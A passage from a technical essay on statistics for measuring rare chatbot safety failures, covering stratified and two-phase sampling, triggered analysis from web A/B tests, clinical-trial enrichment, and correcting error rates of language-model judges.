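For the sample with 100 benign replies, the formula gives 104 out of 10,000, which is a fair warning. For equal thirds, it gives about 3,470, but a simple random sample would need about 16,300 replies to match the equal-thirds sample's relative standard error of 35%. For Neyman's allocation, it gives 8,420, but the true figure is about 33,400.

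Kish's formula is inaccurate here because it assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. The replies with small weights are the most likely to fail, which is the reason for oversampling them. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* cautions that Kish's measure is informative only in special circumstances, as Kish wrote in 1992. The design effect, a broader idea that Rao credits to Kish, gives a more reliable figure. It is the variance of the estimate under the actual design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. The previous section used it for related prompts, where it was above 1. It is 0.61 for equal thirds and 0.30 for Neyman's allocation. Dividing 10,000 by these values gives the true effective sample sizes.

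### One sample for both questions

To estimate prevalence, the best allocation puts most labels in the benign stratum because that stratum is so large. Most labels should instead go to the risky strata when the goal is to measure the mitigation's effect, since it has an effect only there. The table compares five ways to allocate 10,000 labels to each version of the model. The last column gives the relative standard error of the mitigation's effect in the population. That effect is 23.4 failures prevented per 100,000 replies, assuming that the mitigation changes nothing in benign traffic. Each version answers its own sample of prompts, and having both versions answer the same prompts would usually lower the errors in that column.

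| Design | Benign labels | Elevated-risk labels | High-risk labels | Error in prevalence | Error in effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple random sample | about 9,800 | about 190 | about 10 | 45% | 100% |
| Equal thirds | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 35% | 17% |
| Neyman allocation for prevalence | 8,106 | 1,564 | 331 | 25% | 27% |
| Compromise | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 27% | 19% |
| Risky strata only | 0 | 8,224 | 1,776 | no estimate | 12% |

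The compromise estimates prevalence with an error of 27%, only slightly worse than the 25% of the best possible design. It also supplies the 3,000 elevated-risk prompts per version needed for a separate test in that stratum, and many more than the 128 needed in the high-risk stratum. The company can report the unweighted failure rate in each risky stratum to show whether the safeguard works, and weight the same labels to estimate prevalence. Montaquila and Kalton write that surveys commonly oversample for these two reasons, to make the overall figure more precise and to get enough cases in small groups to describe each one separately.

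For this to work, evaluators must assign strata using only the prompt and the conversation before it. If they sorted conversations by the reply, the safeguard could move a conversation to a different stratum, and the two versions' strata would no longer contain the same situations. When both versions answer the same prompts, each prompt's weight applies to both replies.

Almost all the figures in the last column depend on the assumption about benign traffic. If the company drops it and estimates the effect in all three strata, the compromise's error rises from 19% to 79%. The risky strata are measured as well as before, but each of the 6,000 benign replies represents many others, so chance failures among them obscure the effect.

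Sometimes the way the mitigation works justifies the assumption. If a separate program intervenes only when it detects a crisis and logs each intervention, it has no effect on replies where the log shows no intervention. Further training, however, can change any reply, so the company has to check, and 6,000 benign prompts are not enough. Even if the new version caused no new failures on any of them, by the rule of three the rate of new failures could still be as high as 0.05%, or 49 per 100,000 replies overall, which is twice the number the safeguard prevents. To rule out enough new failures to cancel the benefit, the company would need about 12,600 benign prompts with no new failures. At the invented benign rate of 0.01%, it would expect about one failure by chance in a sample that size, so it should plan for a larger one.

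Prevalence also becomes harder to measure as a mitigation reduces it. After the safeguard, benign traffic accounts for 9.8 of the remaining 25.4 failures per 100,000. The relative standard error of the compromise design rises to 51%, and even the best allocation of 10,000 labels only lowers it to 44%. A sample sized from last year's failure rate will be too small once the product has improved.

### Sorting traffic with a cheap classifier

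The calculations so far assume that the company knows which stratum every reply belongs to. Real logs don't have these labels, and reading 10 million conversations to add them would defeat the purpose of sampling. Two-phase sampling solves this problem. Evaluators first collect easily obtained information on a large number of items, use it to form strata, and then draw a smaller sample from each stratum for the measurement that takes more work. Rao credits the theory to a 1938 paper by Neyman, which derived the best size for each phase when the second costs much more per item.

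For a chatbot, a classifier usually scores a large number of replies for risk, and a careful judge or a clinician assesses a small subset. The classifier must score about 331,000 replies to find 331 high-risk ones. If it scores only a sample of the traffic, each stratum's share is also an estimate, but with several hundred thousand replies the extra error is negligible.

The effect of a classifier's mistakes depends on what the evaluator does with unflagged traffic. Suppose a perfect classifier flags all the elevated-risk and high-risk replies together, 2% of traffic. With the best division of 10,000 labels between flagged and unflagged replies, the relative standard error for prevalence is 26%. Now suppose a poor classifier also flags 2% of traffic, but half of what it flags is benign, and it misses half of the elevated-risk replies and half of the high-risk ones. The error rises to 39%,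 which is still better than the 45% of a simple random sample. The estimate remains unbiased because the risky replies that the classifier missed are in the unflagged stratum, where they have a known chance of selection and a weight.

If the company labels only flagged replies, it will report 19.6 failures per 100,000 with the poor classifier, or 40% of the true rate. It could not detect the error from its data, and more labels would only make the wrong figure look more certain. With a perfect classifier it would report 39 per 100,000, which is still too low because failures in benign traffic would go unlabeled. This is why the rates from the Ash study are only lower bounds.

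Trusting a classifier too much can also make the estimate less precise. If the company used 9,000 of its labels on prompts the poor classifier flagged, the relative standard error would be 110%, more than twice that of a simple random sample. Neyman warned in 1934 that wrongly adjusting the sample sizes can be worse than sampling each group in proportion to its size. He recommended proportional sampling when a study has several purposes and nobody can predict which characteristics will matter.

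Marsigli and Lopez de Haro estimated the error rates of six real classifiers from small numbers of labels. They measured each sampling method's efficiency as the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the method. On a breast-cancer data set with 50 labels, picking cases by the model's own uncertainty score did slightly worse than random sampling, with an efficiency of 0.92. Combining the scores with strata raised it to 1.65. With 100 labels on images of handwritten digits, the combination was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. But on another set of digits, adding strata lowered the efficiency from 3.44 to 2.20. Rough scores usually help, but only a pilot can show how much they help on a given product's traffic. The errors in these experiments were also ordinary classification errors, at rates between 0.44% and 19%, and a chatbot's failures can be far rarer.

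A simple precaution against the worst mistakes is to add a small constant to every risk score when setting sampling probabilities, so that even content with a very low score can enter the sample. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) do this for a system at Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They use the score only to set the chance of selection, never as a label. If the classifier in this system gets worse over time, the interval usually widens, but the estimate does not become biased.

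### Correcting a sample after the draw

Evaluators can also apply the strata's known shares after sampling, a method called post-stratification. Suppose the company draws 10,000 replies completely at random. It expects ten from the high-risk stratum but may get six or fifteen. If it gets fifteen, the plain failure rate will tend to be too high. The company can sort the sample into strata, compute each stratum's failure rate and combine the rates using the true shares, as in Neyman's formula. This removes the error from drawing too many or too few replies from each stratum.

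Post-stratification improves precision only slightly when failures are rare. In the invented traffic, it lowers the relative standard error of a random sample from 45% to about 44%. It can't add the high-risk replies that the sample lacks. Its more important use is correcting gaps in coverage, and Montaquila and Kalton recommend it for this purpose. If users who share their data discuss mental health half as often as other users, an evaluator who knows this can double the weight of those conversations. The correction depends on the assumption that conversations about mental health go wrong equally often in both groups.

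Prompts written by hand were never part of the traffic, so they have no selection probability whose inverse could serve as a weight. An evaluator can still weight their results by each topic's share of traffic, as Yu and colleagues propose, but this doesn't show whether the prompts are as hard as real ones. If the company's staff write high-risk prompts that are somewhat harder than real ones, and the model fails on 40% of them instead of 20%, the estimated prevalence rises from 48.8 to 68.8 per 100,000. Writing more prompts of the same difficulty would not correct this error.

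Neyman's paper was largely an argument against samples of this kind, which he called purposive. The Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had wanted to keep a representative part of the 1921 census and discard the rest. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample's averages for seven characteristics closely matched the national ones. The averages for other characteristics often didn't match, and the distributions of values matched even less well, including for the original seven. Neyman concluded that a purposive sample is accurate only if certain hypotheses hold, and that testing them would take a separate, extensive inquiry. He attributed good results from such samples to the investigator's "uncontrollable intuition" and to luck.

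A prompt set that matches real traffic in topic, length and language could have the same problem, because it might still differ from real traffic in whatever makes the model fail.

Neyman allowed an exception for studies of how one quantity changes with another, where it can help to choose items deliberately across a wide range of values. Hand-written prompts suit this purpose. A team could write versions of the same conversation in which the user's distress ranges from barely visible to explicit, and measure where the safeguard starts to work. The result would describe the model's behavior but not how often users write such messages.

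### When to trust a model instead of the weights

The estimators above use design-based inference, which treats each reply's outcome as fixed and only the selection of replies as random. Its guarantees therefore depend only on the selection probabilities. Model-based inference instead fits a statistical model of the outcomes to the data, for example one that assumes similar groups have similar failure rates.

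The best-known attack on the design-based approach is a story in Basu (1971), *The Circus Example*. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of his 50 elephants by weighing only one. He plans to weigh Sambo, who was of average weight three years ago, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this is not a probability sample, so they agree to give Sambo a 99% chance of selection and split the remaining 1% equally among the other 49 elephants. They draw Sambo. The statistician then insists on the Horvitz-Thompson estimate, which multiplies Sambo's weight by 100/99 and so puts the whole herd at little more than the weight of one elephant. If they had drawn Jumbo, the biggest of the herd, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

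The estimator in the story is unbiased, but every estimate it can produce is absurd. The company that labeled 100 benign replies has a similar problem, with a 99% chance of an estimate that is too low and a 1% chance of one that is 20 times too high. Strief and Meeden explain in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson* that the estimator works best when the values are roughly proportional to the selection probabilities. Sambo weighs about as much as the average elephant but was 4,851 times as likely to be chosen as any other. A sampling plan for chatbot replies should therefore give replies a low chance of selection only where failures are also rare, and never so low that one unexpected failure determines the estimate.

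A better formula also removes part of Basu's problem. Dividing the weighted total by the sum of the sampling weights, then multiplying by 50, gives 50 times the weight of whichever elephant was chosen. This ratio estimator is slightly biased in general but much more stable here. Survey statisticians have long accepted some bias in return for stability, asking only that an estimate approach the truth as the sample grows. Rao quotes a 1983 paper which argued that insisting on unbiasedness "often results in much larger mean squared error than necessary". The ratio formula does not help the company with 100 benign replies, however, because its sampling weights already add up to the right total.

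A model can help there, through shrinkage, which pulls an unstable estimate toward what other evidence suggests. Suppose earlier versions of the chatbot failed on about one benign reply in 10,000, and the company treats this knowledge as equivalent to 10,000 replies with one failure. It adds its new data to these:

estimated benign failure rate = (1 + new failures) / (10,000 + new replies)

With no failures in 100 new replies, the estimated rate is 0.0099% and the estimated prevalence is 48.7 per 100,000. With one failure, they are 0.0198% and 58 per 100,000. These prevalence estimates are far better than the 39 and 1,019 per 100,000 that the weights alone would give.

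But the model is right here because the benign failure rate has not changed. If a fault in the new version raised that rate to 1%, the true prevalence would be 1,019 per 100,000, and one failure in 100 benign replies would be the expected result. The weighted estimate would then be correct, while the shrunken one would stay at 58, too low by a factor of more than 17. An evaluation of a new mitigation is partly meant to find such faults, so a method that discounts them because of the old version's record needs careful justification.

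Brewer, who reviewed the long controversy between the two schools, argues for using both. Evaluators can reasonably do so by using models to guide the sampling and keeping the weights for the main estimate. They can report a shrunken estimate next to it and state the assumed prior. Where the two estimates differ sharply, as they do after one benign failure in 100, the easiest remedy is to collect more data from the stratum that caused the difference. If the benign failure rate had risen to 1%, we would expect ten failures in another 1,000 benign replies, whereas if it were still 0.01%, there would be a 90% chance of finding none.

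## What randomised experiments in web products and medicine show

Web companies and drug developers dealt with dilution long before chatbot evaluations existed. Both run randomised experiments, in which chance decides who gets the new version or drug, and in both fields the change often can't affect most participants. For example, a search engine's new weather panel does nothing for someone looking up a recipe. Web companies mostly handle this by leaving people the change could not have reached out of the analysis, while drug developers mostly handle it by choosing which patients to enrol.

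### Triggered analysis

In a web experiment, or A/B test, a company randomly splits its users into a treatment group, which gets a new feature, and a control group, which doesn't. *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) describes how Microsoft tests features that few users of its search engine Bing encounter. A feature triggers when it appears, or would have appeared, in response to what the user did. Some features trigger in less than 0.1% of traffic. For any feature that triggers in less than 20%, Microsoft requires a triggered analysis, which covers only the data the feature could have affected.

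The analysis can select users or sessions (single visits). A user-level analysis keeps everything a person does from their first triggered session onward. A session-level analysis keeps only the triggered sessions, which makes it more sensitive, but it assumes that the feature doesn't affect later visits.

Users in the control group never see the feature, so the company needs a record of when they would have seen it. Engineers call this counterfactual logging. If a chatbot shows a helpline banner when a classifier detects a crisis, the classifier would also have to run for the control group, without showing the banner. Otherwise the company would be comparing people in crisis with everyone in the control group.

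*Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Airbnb, gives a rule of thumb for the benefit. The variance of the estimated effect falls roughly in proportion to the share of users who trigger, so if 5% trigger, the variance is about 20 times smaller.

That rule is too optimistic for rare failures. Suppose the invented company runs a live experiment, and its trigger catches every elevated-risk and high-risk reply, or 2% of traffic. Analyzing all traffic takes about 106,000 replies per version. Triggered analysis takes about 1,540 risky replies, but the company has to collect about 77,000 replies to find them, so it needs 27% less traffic, not 98% less. The rule works for search engines because untriggered users' clicks and searches vary as much as everyone else's, which adds noise. Benign chatbot replies seldom fail, so they add little noise. Triggering reduces labeling much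 more than traffic, since a judge has to read only 1,540 replies per version.

### Converting the result to the whole population

A triggered analysis gives the effect on the people a feature reached. To get the effect on everyone, analysts commonly use this formula:

overall effect = effect on triggered users × (triggered users / all users)

It is the dilution sum with a single affected stratum. Deng and Hu prove that it is correct for quantities that add up across sessions, such as the number of searches, as long as the feature changes nothing outside the triggered data. Many web measures are instead averages of averages. For example, analysts calculate each user's success rate and then average those rates so that a few heavy users don't dominate. For these measures, they often multiply again by the average share of a user's sessions that triggered.

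Deng and Hu show this error with an example of two users, measuring the time each takes to find a good result. The first user has two sessions, and the feature triggers in one, saving 100 milliseconds. The second has ten sessions, and the feature triggers in one, saving 20 milliseconds. The average saving in triggered sessions is 60 milliseconds, and the average share of sessions triggered is 30% (the mean of 50% and 10%), so multiplying them gives 18 milliseconds. But the first user saves an average of 50 milliseconds per session and the second saves 2, so the true mean across users is 26 milliseconds.

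The formula fails because the user with the larger saving also triggered the feature in a larger share of sessions. The correct method multiplies each user's effect by that user's own trigger rate, then averages the results. In some of Microsoft's experiments, the error was large enough to put the formula's answer outside the 95% interval calculated from all the data.

A chatbot evaluator could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the invented company tests its safeguard on equal numbers of elevated-risk and high-risk prompts. The failure rate falls by 0.6 percentage points on the first group and 12 points on the second, an average of 6.3 points. Multiplying that average by the 2% of traffic that is risky gives 126 failures prevented per 100,000 replies, more than five times the true figure of 23.4. The estimate is too high because high-risk prompts, where the safeguard has its largest effect,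 make up half of the test set but only a twentieth of risky traffic.

### Checking and using the untriggered data

Analysts who use triggered analysis assume that the change has no effect on the data they leave out. They can test this by comparing the two groups on those data. Deng and Hu did so for three Bing experiments with 28 to 40 million users each and found no significant differences (p = 0.23, 0.38 and 0.55). They acknowledge that such a test can never prove there is no effect, but accept the assumption because it is the simpler explanation.

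That choice is reasonable for a search panel but riskier for a safeguard added by further training, where a very small rise in benign failures could cancel the whole benefit. A feature can also have effects when it isn't visible. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) reports that an experiment can have a different effect on days when a user triggers the feature than on other days.

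Deng and Hu prefer a method that keeps all the data and uses the untriggered part to cancel noise:

adjusted effect = difference in all data − θ × difference in untriggered data

If the feature can't affect the untriggered data, any difference there between the treatment and control groups is due to chance, perhaps because the treatment group got more skilled searchers. Subtracting θ times that difference from the main result removes some of this chance variation. The subtracted term is zero on average, so the estimate stays unbiased for any θ. The best θ reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the measure in all data and in untriggered data. For additive measures, setting θ to 1 gives the simple conversion formula again.

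In the Bing experiment with the rarest feature, which triggered in 1.3% of sessions, the session-level version of this method left only 1.75% of the original variance. For a feature that triggered in 60% of sessions, it left 46%. Applying the correct conversion formula directly to the second experiment made the variance 31% larger than in the plain analysis, because trigger rates vary widely between users.

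Counterfactual logging is impossible when users choose whether to turn a feature on, because nobody can observe which control users would have done so if offered it. Deng and colleagues reweight the control group to resemble the treated users who declined the feature, and use the difference between these two groups as a correction, which should average zero. They tested this in an experiment with 2.5 million users, where 5% of those offered the feature activated it. Their first version cut the variance by a factor of 125, but the correction clearly did not average zero (p = 10⁻³⁴), so the estimate was biased. After they added two measures of how active users were during the experiment, the correction passed this test, and the variance was still 59 times smaller than in the plain comparison. An evaluator of an opt-in chatbot safeguard would face the same problem, and should check that the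 correction averages zero before trusting the most precise estimate.

### Looking for cases where the versions differ

Das, Lee and Sinha (2024), in *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity*, define a trigger in a way that suits comparisons of models. At Amazon, they count a page view as a trigger if the old and new models would have produced different outputs, such as a different order of product photos. A product's trigger intensity is the share of its views that are triggers. In their analysis, they expect a larger effect on products with a higher intensity.

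Running both models on every view would cost tens of millions of dollars, so Das and colleagues check only a random sample of each product's views. Sampling makes the measured intensities noisy, which pulls the estimated effect toward zero. In simulations with 2,000 products, this bias became very small once they checked more than about 20 views per product. They applied the method to 92 changes tested in 37 real experiments, checking 10 to 70 views per product. The average standard error fell by 36%, and the number of changes significant at the 5% level rose from 21 to 31. (The paper gives the rise as 44%, which matches its figures for the 10% level.) They found no significant difference between the new estimates and the usual ones, although 22 of the 92 had the opposite sign. Opposite signs aren't surprising for effects so close to zero, but they mean the comparison could not have revealed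 a modest bias.

Twenty views would be far too few for a rare trigger. If the models' outputs differed in 2% of each product's views, the paper's formula implies the estimate would be about 70% too low. Reducing the bias to 5% would take more than 900 views per product. A crisis safeguard intervenes about as rarely, so its evaluator would do better to log every intervention.

The definition also needs changing for chatbots, because two versions almost never produce identical text, and neither do two runs of the same version. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) extends triggering to systems that choose their outputs at random. The method weights each result by the difference between the two versions' probabilities of producing that output. An output that both versions are equally likely to produce gets a weight of zero, since it adds noise but carries no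 information about the difference. Jeunen proves that, with a suitable baseline, this weighting never increases the variance, but tests it only in simulations. The method is hard to apply to language models because the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time), which can take a lot of computation or be numerically unstable.

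Gupta and Maji (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing*, also change which outputs users see. They show each output with probability proportional to the gap between the two versions' probabilities of producing it, multiplied by the remaining uncertainty about its result. This is close to Neyman's rule, which samples each group in proportion to its size times its spread. In their simulations, the best design needed 39–51% of the traffic that an evenly split test needed for the same accuracy. They also reserve 5% of traffic for outputs chosen uniformly at random, in case their uncertainty estimates are wrong.

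Evaluators can borrow the idea for labeling, though no company should show people in crisis a reply because it is informative. Both versions could answer a large set of prompts offline, and a quick comparison could find the pairs of replies that differ in substance. A careful judge would then label most of those pairs and a random sample of the rest. The estimated difference remains unbiased if the evaluator samples each pair as a unit and weights both replies equally.

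### Choosing patients for drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term "enrichment" for selecting patients in whom a trial is more likely to detect a drug's effect, if the drug has one. Its 2019 guidance for drug companies, *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness*, describes three broad ways to do this: prognostic enrichment, predictive enrichment, and reducing random variation, for example by leaving out patients who improve without treatment.

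Prognostic enrichment selects patients who are likely to have the event that the drug is meant to prevent. In the guidance's example, a drug that halves mortality lowers it from 10% to 5% in a high-risk group and from 1% to 0.5% in a low-risk group. The relative effect is the same, but the absolute reduction is ten times larger in the high-risk group. By the sample-size formula for two proportions, a trial would need about 430 patients per arm in the high-risk group and about 4,660 per arm in the low-risk group.

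Trials of enalapril, a drug for heart failure, followed this pattern. The first, called CONSENSUS, enrolled only 253 patients, all with the most severe form of the disease. In the placebo group, 44% died within six months, and the drug reduced mortality by 40%. Later trials in less ill patients needed 2,000 to 4,000 people and had to count other events along with deaths. The relative benefit was also larger in the sickest patients, so applying the 40% figure to milder cases would have overestimated the drug's effect. The invented safeguard removes 60% of failures in both risky strata, but a real one would have to be tested in each because its effect may differ between them.

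Predictive enrichment selects trial patients who are likely to respond to the drug, usually by a biological marker. The breast cancer drug trastuzumab acts on a receptor called HER2, which about a quarter of breast cancers overproduce. In patients with such tumors, the drug extended median survival by about five months. The FDA estimates that a trial in all patients would have shown a gain of less than two months, which might not have justified approving a drug that can damage the heart.

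A trial can be much smaller if it leaves out patients who can't respond to the treatment. Suppose a drug works only in patients with a certain marker, and a quarter of patients have it. A trial of all patients then needs 16 times as many people as a trial of those with the marker, because the average effect is a quarter as large and the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

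Benign prompts increase the required sample size less than patients without the marker do, because those patients still die of their disease and their deaths add noise. If a quarter of an evaluation set is high-risk and the rest never causes failures, the invented company needs about 585 prompts per version, 4.6 times the 128 it needs with high-risk prompts alone. Prompts on which both versions often fail are the closest equivalent to patients without the marker. If both versions failed on 20% of the prompts that aren't high-risk, the company would need about 2,620 prompts per version.

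A set made only of high-risk prompts is enriched in both senses, because failures are common there and the safeguard can prevent them. But failures can also be common where the safeguard has no effect. For example, a safeguard trained only on English conversations might do nothing for people in crisis who write in Polish, although their risk is just as high. A set selected by risk would then still be diluted by prompts the safeguard doesn't affect.

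### Why trials include patients who may not benefit

The FDA's main concern about enrichment is whether the results apply beyond the selected patients. A trial that enrolls only patients with the marker overstates how well the drug would work in unselected patients and provides no direct evidence about those without the marker. The agency therefore encourages companies to include some patients without the marker in most trials that use predictive enrichment, unless earlier studies or a well-understood mechanism show that these patients won't respond.

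Markers seldom divide patients cleanly into those who respond to a drug and those who don't, and doctors may prescribe the drug more widely than the trial supports. If only 10% of patients have the marker, harm to the other 90% could outweigh the benefit. Similarly, if most of a chatbot's traffic is benign, the harm from over-refusal could outweigh the benefit of a safety mitigation.

The recommended design is close to the stratified sampling that evaluators can use. Researchers first determine each patient's marker status, then randomize separately within each group. They make the group with the marker large enough for the main test and set the size of the group without it separately. The FDA warns that the group without the marker will usually be too small to detect or rule out an effect, so it gives only a rough estimate.

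Poor patient selection is more dangerous in a noninferiority trial, which is meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. In a trial meant to show a benefit, including too many low-risk patients makes success less likely but doesn't create false evidence that the drug works. In a noninferiority trial, it can make an inferior drug look acceptable, because few patients in either group have the event. Companies make a similar comparison when they check that a new model is no less safe than the last. Suppose the failure rate on high-risk prompts doubles from 8% to 16%. If only 1% of the prompts in the evaluation set are high-risk, this adds just 0.08 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and the new model would easily pass a test that allowed a rise of half a point.

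Some trials enroll only patients whose current treatment has failed, much as evaluators collect prompts on which the old model failed. In one trial, patients whose severe high blood pressure had not responded to a three-drug combination received either the new drug captopril or the same combination again. After eight weeks, 36 of the 66 patients on captopril had responded, but so had 7 of the 30 on the combination, as regression to the mean would predict. Without that second group, captopril would have appeared responsible for the whole improvement. An evaluator who collects prompts on which an old model failed should likewise run the old model on them again.

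Choosing the right participants or prompts cannot make up for a bad measure of success. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death after a heart attack. It enrolled only patients in whom the drugs had already reduced these beats by at least 70%, yet the drugs more than doubled mortality. A chatbot evaluation that counted helpline numbers instead of assessing whether replies were safe could be just as misleading, even with well-chosen prompts.

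### How prompts differ from patients and users

Evaluators can run both versions of a chatbot on the same prompt, so they see both outcomes and can use a paired test. This is a large advantage over an ordinary medical trial, where a patient gets either the drug or the placebo and nobody can observe what would have happened with the other. Counterfactual logging takes special engineering in a live product, but in a chatbot evaluation it only requires running the second version.

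The advantage lasts for only one reply, because the user's next message depends on what the chatbot said, and the two conversations then diverge. Someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the request, leave, or try another product, and someone who gets a good reply may come back a week later. A test on fixed prompts doesn't capture these reactions. To measure them, a company has to randomize users in a live experiment and follow everything they do after the first sign of crisis, as in a user-level triggered analysis.

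A mitigation can also change which prompts people send. A drug trial fixes its pool of patients before treatment starts, but people who find a chatbot helpful in a crisis may turn to it more often. Deng and Hu note that a good search feature can encourage people to attempt harder tasks, on which they succeed less often. If the invented safeguard doubled high-risk prompts from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic, prevalence after the change would be 33.4 failures per 100,000 replies instead of 25.4, with the same failure rate in each stratum. People who want harmful help look for wordings that still work, so a fixed set of prompts gradually becomes less representative of the requests the model receives.

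## What validation studies show about judges when harm is rare

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. In practice, a language model judge does most of the labeling, and two numbers describe its mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good replies that it flags.

If p is the true failure rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, the judge flags s × p of all replies correctly and f × (1 − p) of them wrongly:

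measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the invented company's judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies. Before the safeguard, it measures:

0.9 × 0.000488 + 0.001 × 0.999512 = 0.001439

Before the safeguard, the measured rate is about 144 failures per 100,000 replies, nearly three times the true rate of 48.8. After the safeguard, the measured rate is 123 per 100,000, so a real reduction of 48% is measured as 15%.

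False positives cause almost all of this distortion. The judge wrongly flags about 100 good replies per 100,000 in both versions, which dilutes the measured reduction just as benign failures do. If the judge missed 10% of failures but never flagged a good reply, the measured rates would be 43.9 and 22.9, and the reduction would still be 48%. Dobi and colleagues point out that missed failures can lower a measured rate only by the share missed, while the relative error from false positives is roughly f/p, which grows without limit as failures become rarer.

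A less sensitive judge can therefore be better for comparing two versions. A judge that caught only 60% of failures but wrongly flagged 0.005% of good replies would show flagged replies falling from 34.3 to 20.2 per 100,000, a drop of 41%. The comparison is reliable only if the judge misses the same share of failures in both versions.

The absolute reduction is much less distorted, because most of the false positives cancel when the evaluator subtracts one measured rate from the other. The measured difference is (s − f) times the true one, or 21.0 per 100,000 instead of 23.4. But the false positives still add noise, so detecting the difference takes about 472,000 random replies per version instead of 106,000.

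On high-risk prompts, the same judge measures a fall from 18.1% to 7.3%, which is the correct 60% reduction. On elevated-risk prompts, it measures 1.0% before the safeguard, which is almost exactly right because the good replies it wrongly flags happen to offset the failures it misses. After the safeguard, it measures 0.46% instead of 0.4%, so the reduction looks like 54% instead of 60%, even though the starting rate was nearly correct.

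### How many flags are correct

In random traffic, only 31% of the invented judge's flags are real failures before the safeguard, and 19% after it. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools for predicting violent crime, gives the general rule that s/f must be at least (1 − p)/p for at least half of all flags to be correct. That minimum is 99 when 1% of cases are positive, and about 2,050 at the invented company's original failure rate. The s/f of the company's judge is 900.

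Real tools can perform much worse. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models that look for faulty citations in papers. If 2% of citations were faulty, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Its judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and a second model did not confirm 94% of those flags. The team then rewrote the grading instructions for 21 judges to count only clear failures, chose the best model for each judge, and for most of them required several runs to agree before flagging a reply. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share that reviewers confirmed rose from 0.6% to 49%.

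The new judges also caught all 570 failures in a set of deliberately obvious ones, but this is limited evidence of their sensitivity. Some judges had only 12 such cases, and catching all 12 gives a 95% lower limit of 73.5% on sensitivity. The set also doesn't measure how many subtle failures the judges now miss because of the stricter instructions.

### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which its authors published in 1978 for disease screening:

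estimated true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

For the invented company, this gives (0.001439 − 0.001) / 0.899 = 0.000488, the true prevalence. The correction is exact if the company knows s and f exactly, but it has to estimate them from replies that people have checked. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[var(measured rate) + p² × var(s) + (1 − p)² × var(f)] / (s − f)²

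When failures are rare, p² is tiny and (1 − p)² is almost 1, so nearly all of the uncertainty about the judge comes from f. Suppose people check 10,000 good replies and find that the judge wrongly flagged ten. The estimate of f is 0.1%, with a standard error of √(0.001 × 0.999 / 10,000), or about 0.03 percentage points. That is 32 per 100,000, which becomes 35 after dividing by 0.899. The prevalence the company is trying to measure is only 48.8 per 100,000, or 25.4 after the safeguard, and running the judge on more replies would not reduce this standard error.

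People would have to check about 520,000 good replies to bring the error down to 10% of the original prevalence. If they labeled random replies without using the judge, 205,000 would be enough.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a condition for when the corrected estimate is more precise than the same number of human labels used directly. The invented judge would meet this condition only if the true failure rate were above about 139 per 100,000. Judges can fail the condition even when the outcome is common. None of the seven judges they tested met it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies. With one of these judges, their method's 95% intervals for six models' win rates still contained the true rate in 95–99% of trials, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

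*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a task that suits it better. A GPT-5.4 judge decided whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers made similar points. It wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs in a human-checked set, and the researchers used that rate to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The 95% interval for the rate runs from about 1% to 9%. That uncertainty may be tolerable when many pairs are similar, but it would make the correction useless for a harm that occurs once in 2,000 replies.

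Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to make such estimates more stable by estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within ranges that are plausible given the human labels. On a collection of replies labeled for safety, this lowered the mean squared error by about 9% compared with existing methods. When human labels were scarce, grouping the replies by the judge's confidence and applying the method to each group separately lowered the error by over 30%. If the ranges are wrong, the estimate is biased, and more data does not remove the bias. By their formula, a small mistake about the false positive rate would bias the invented company's estimate about 2,000 times as much as an equal mistake about sensitivity.

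### When the judge treats the two versions differently

An evaluator who only wants the absolute reduction can avoid much of this problem by dividing the measured difference of 21.0 by s − f. The result is 23.4, and an error of 0.03 percentage points in f hardly changes it. But the method works only if the judge has the same error rates on both versions.

A mitigation can easily break that requirement, because it changes how the model writes. If the mitigation raised the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.12%, the measured rate afterward would be 143 per 100,000, and nearly all of the measured improvement would disappear. If it lowered the false positive rate to 0.08%, the measured improvement would almost double. To detect the rise to 0.12%, people would have to check about 430,000 good replies from each version.

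*SARSteer* (2025), which tests a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, shows how the rate could rise. People checked 500 of the judge's verdicts and found that it had wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe replies and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. In all 43, the model refused, then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative. A crisis safeguard may well teach a model to write such replies, and a judge with this weakness would then count some of the safeguard's successes as failures.

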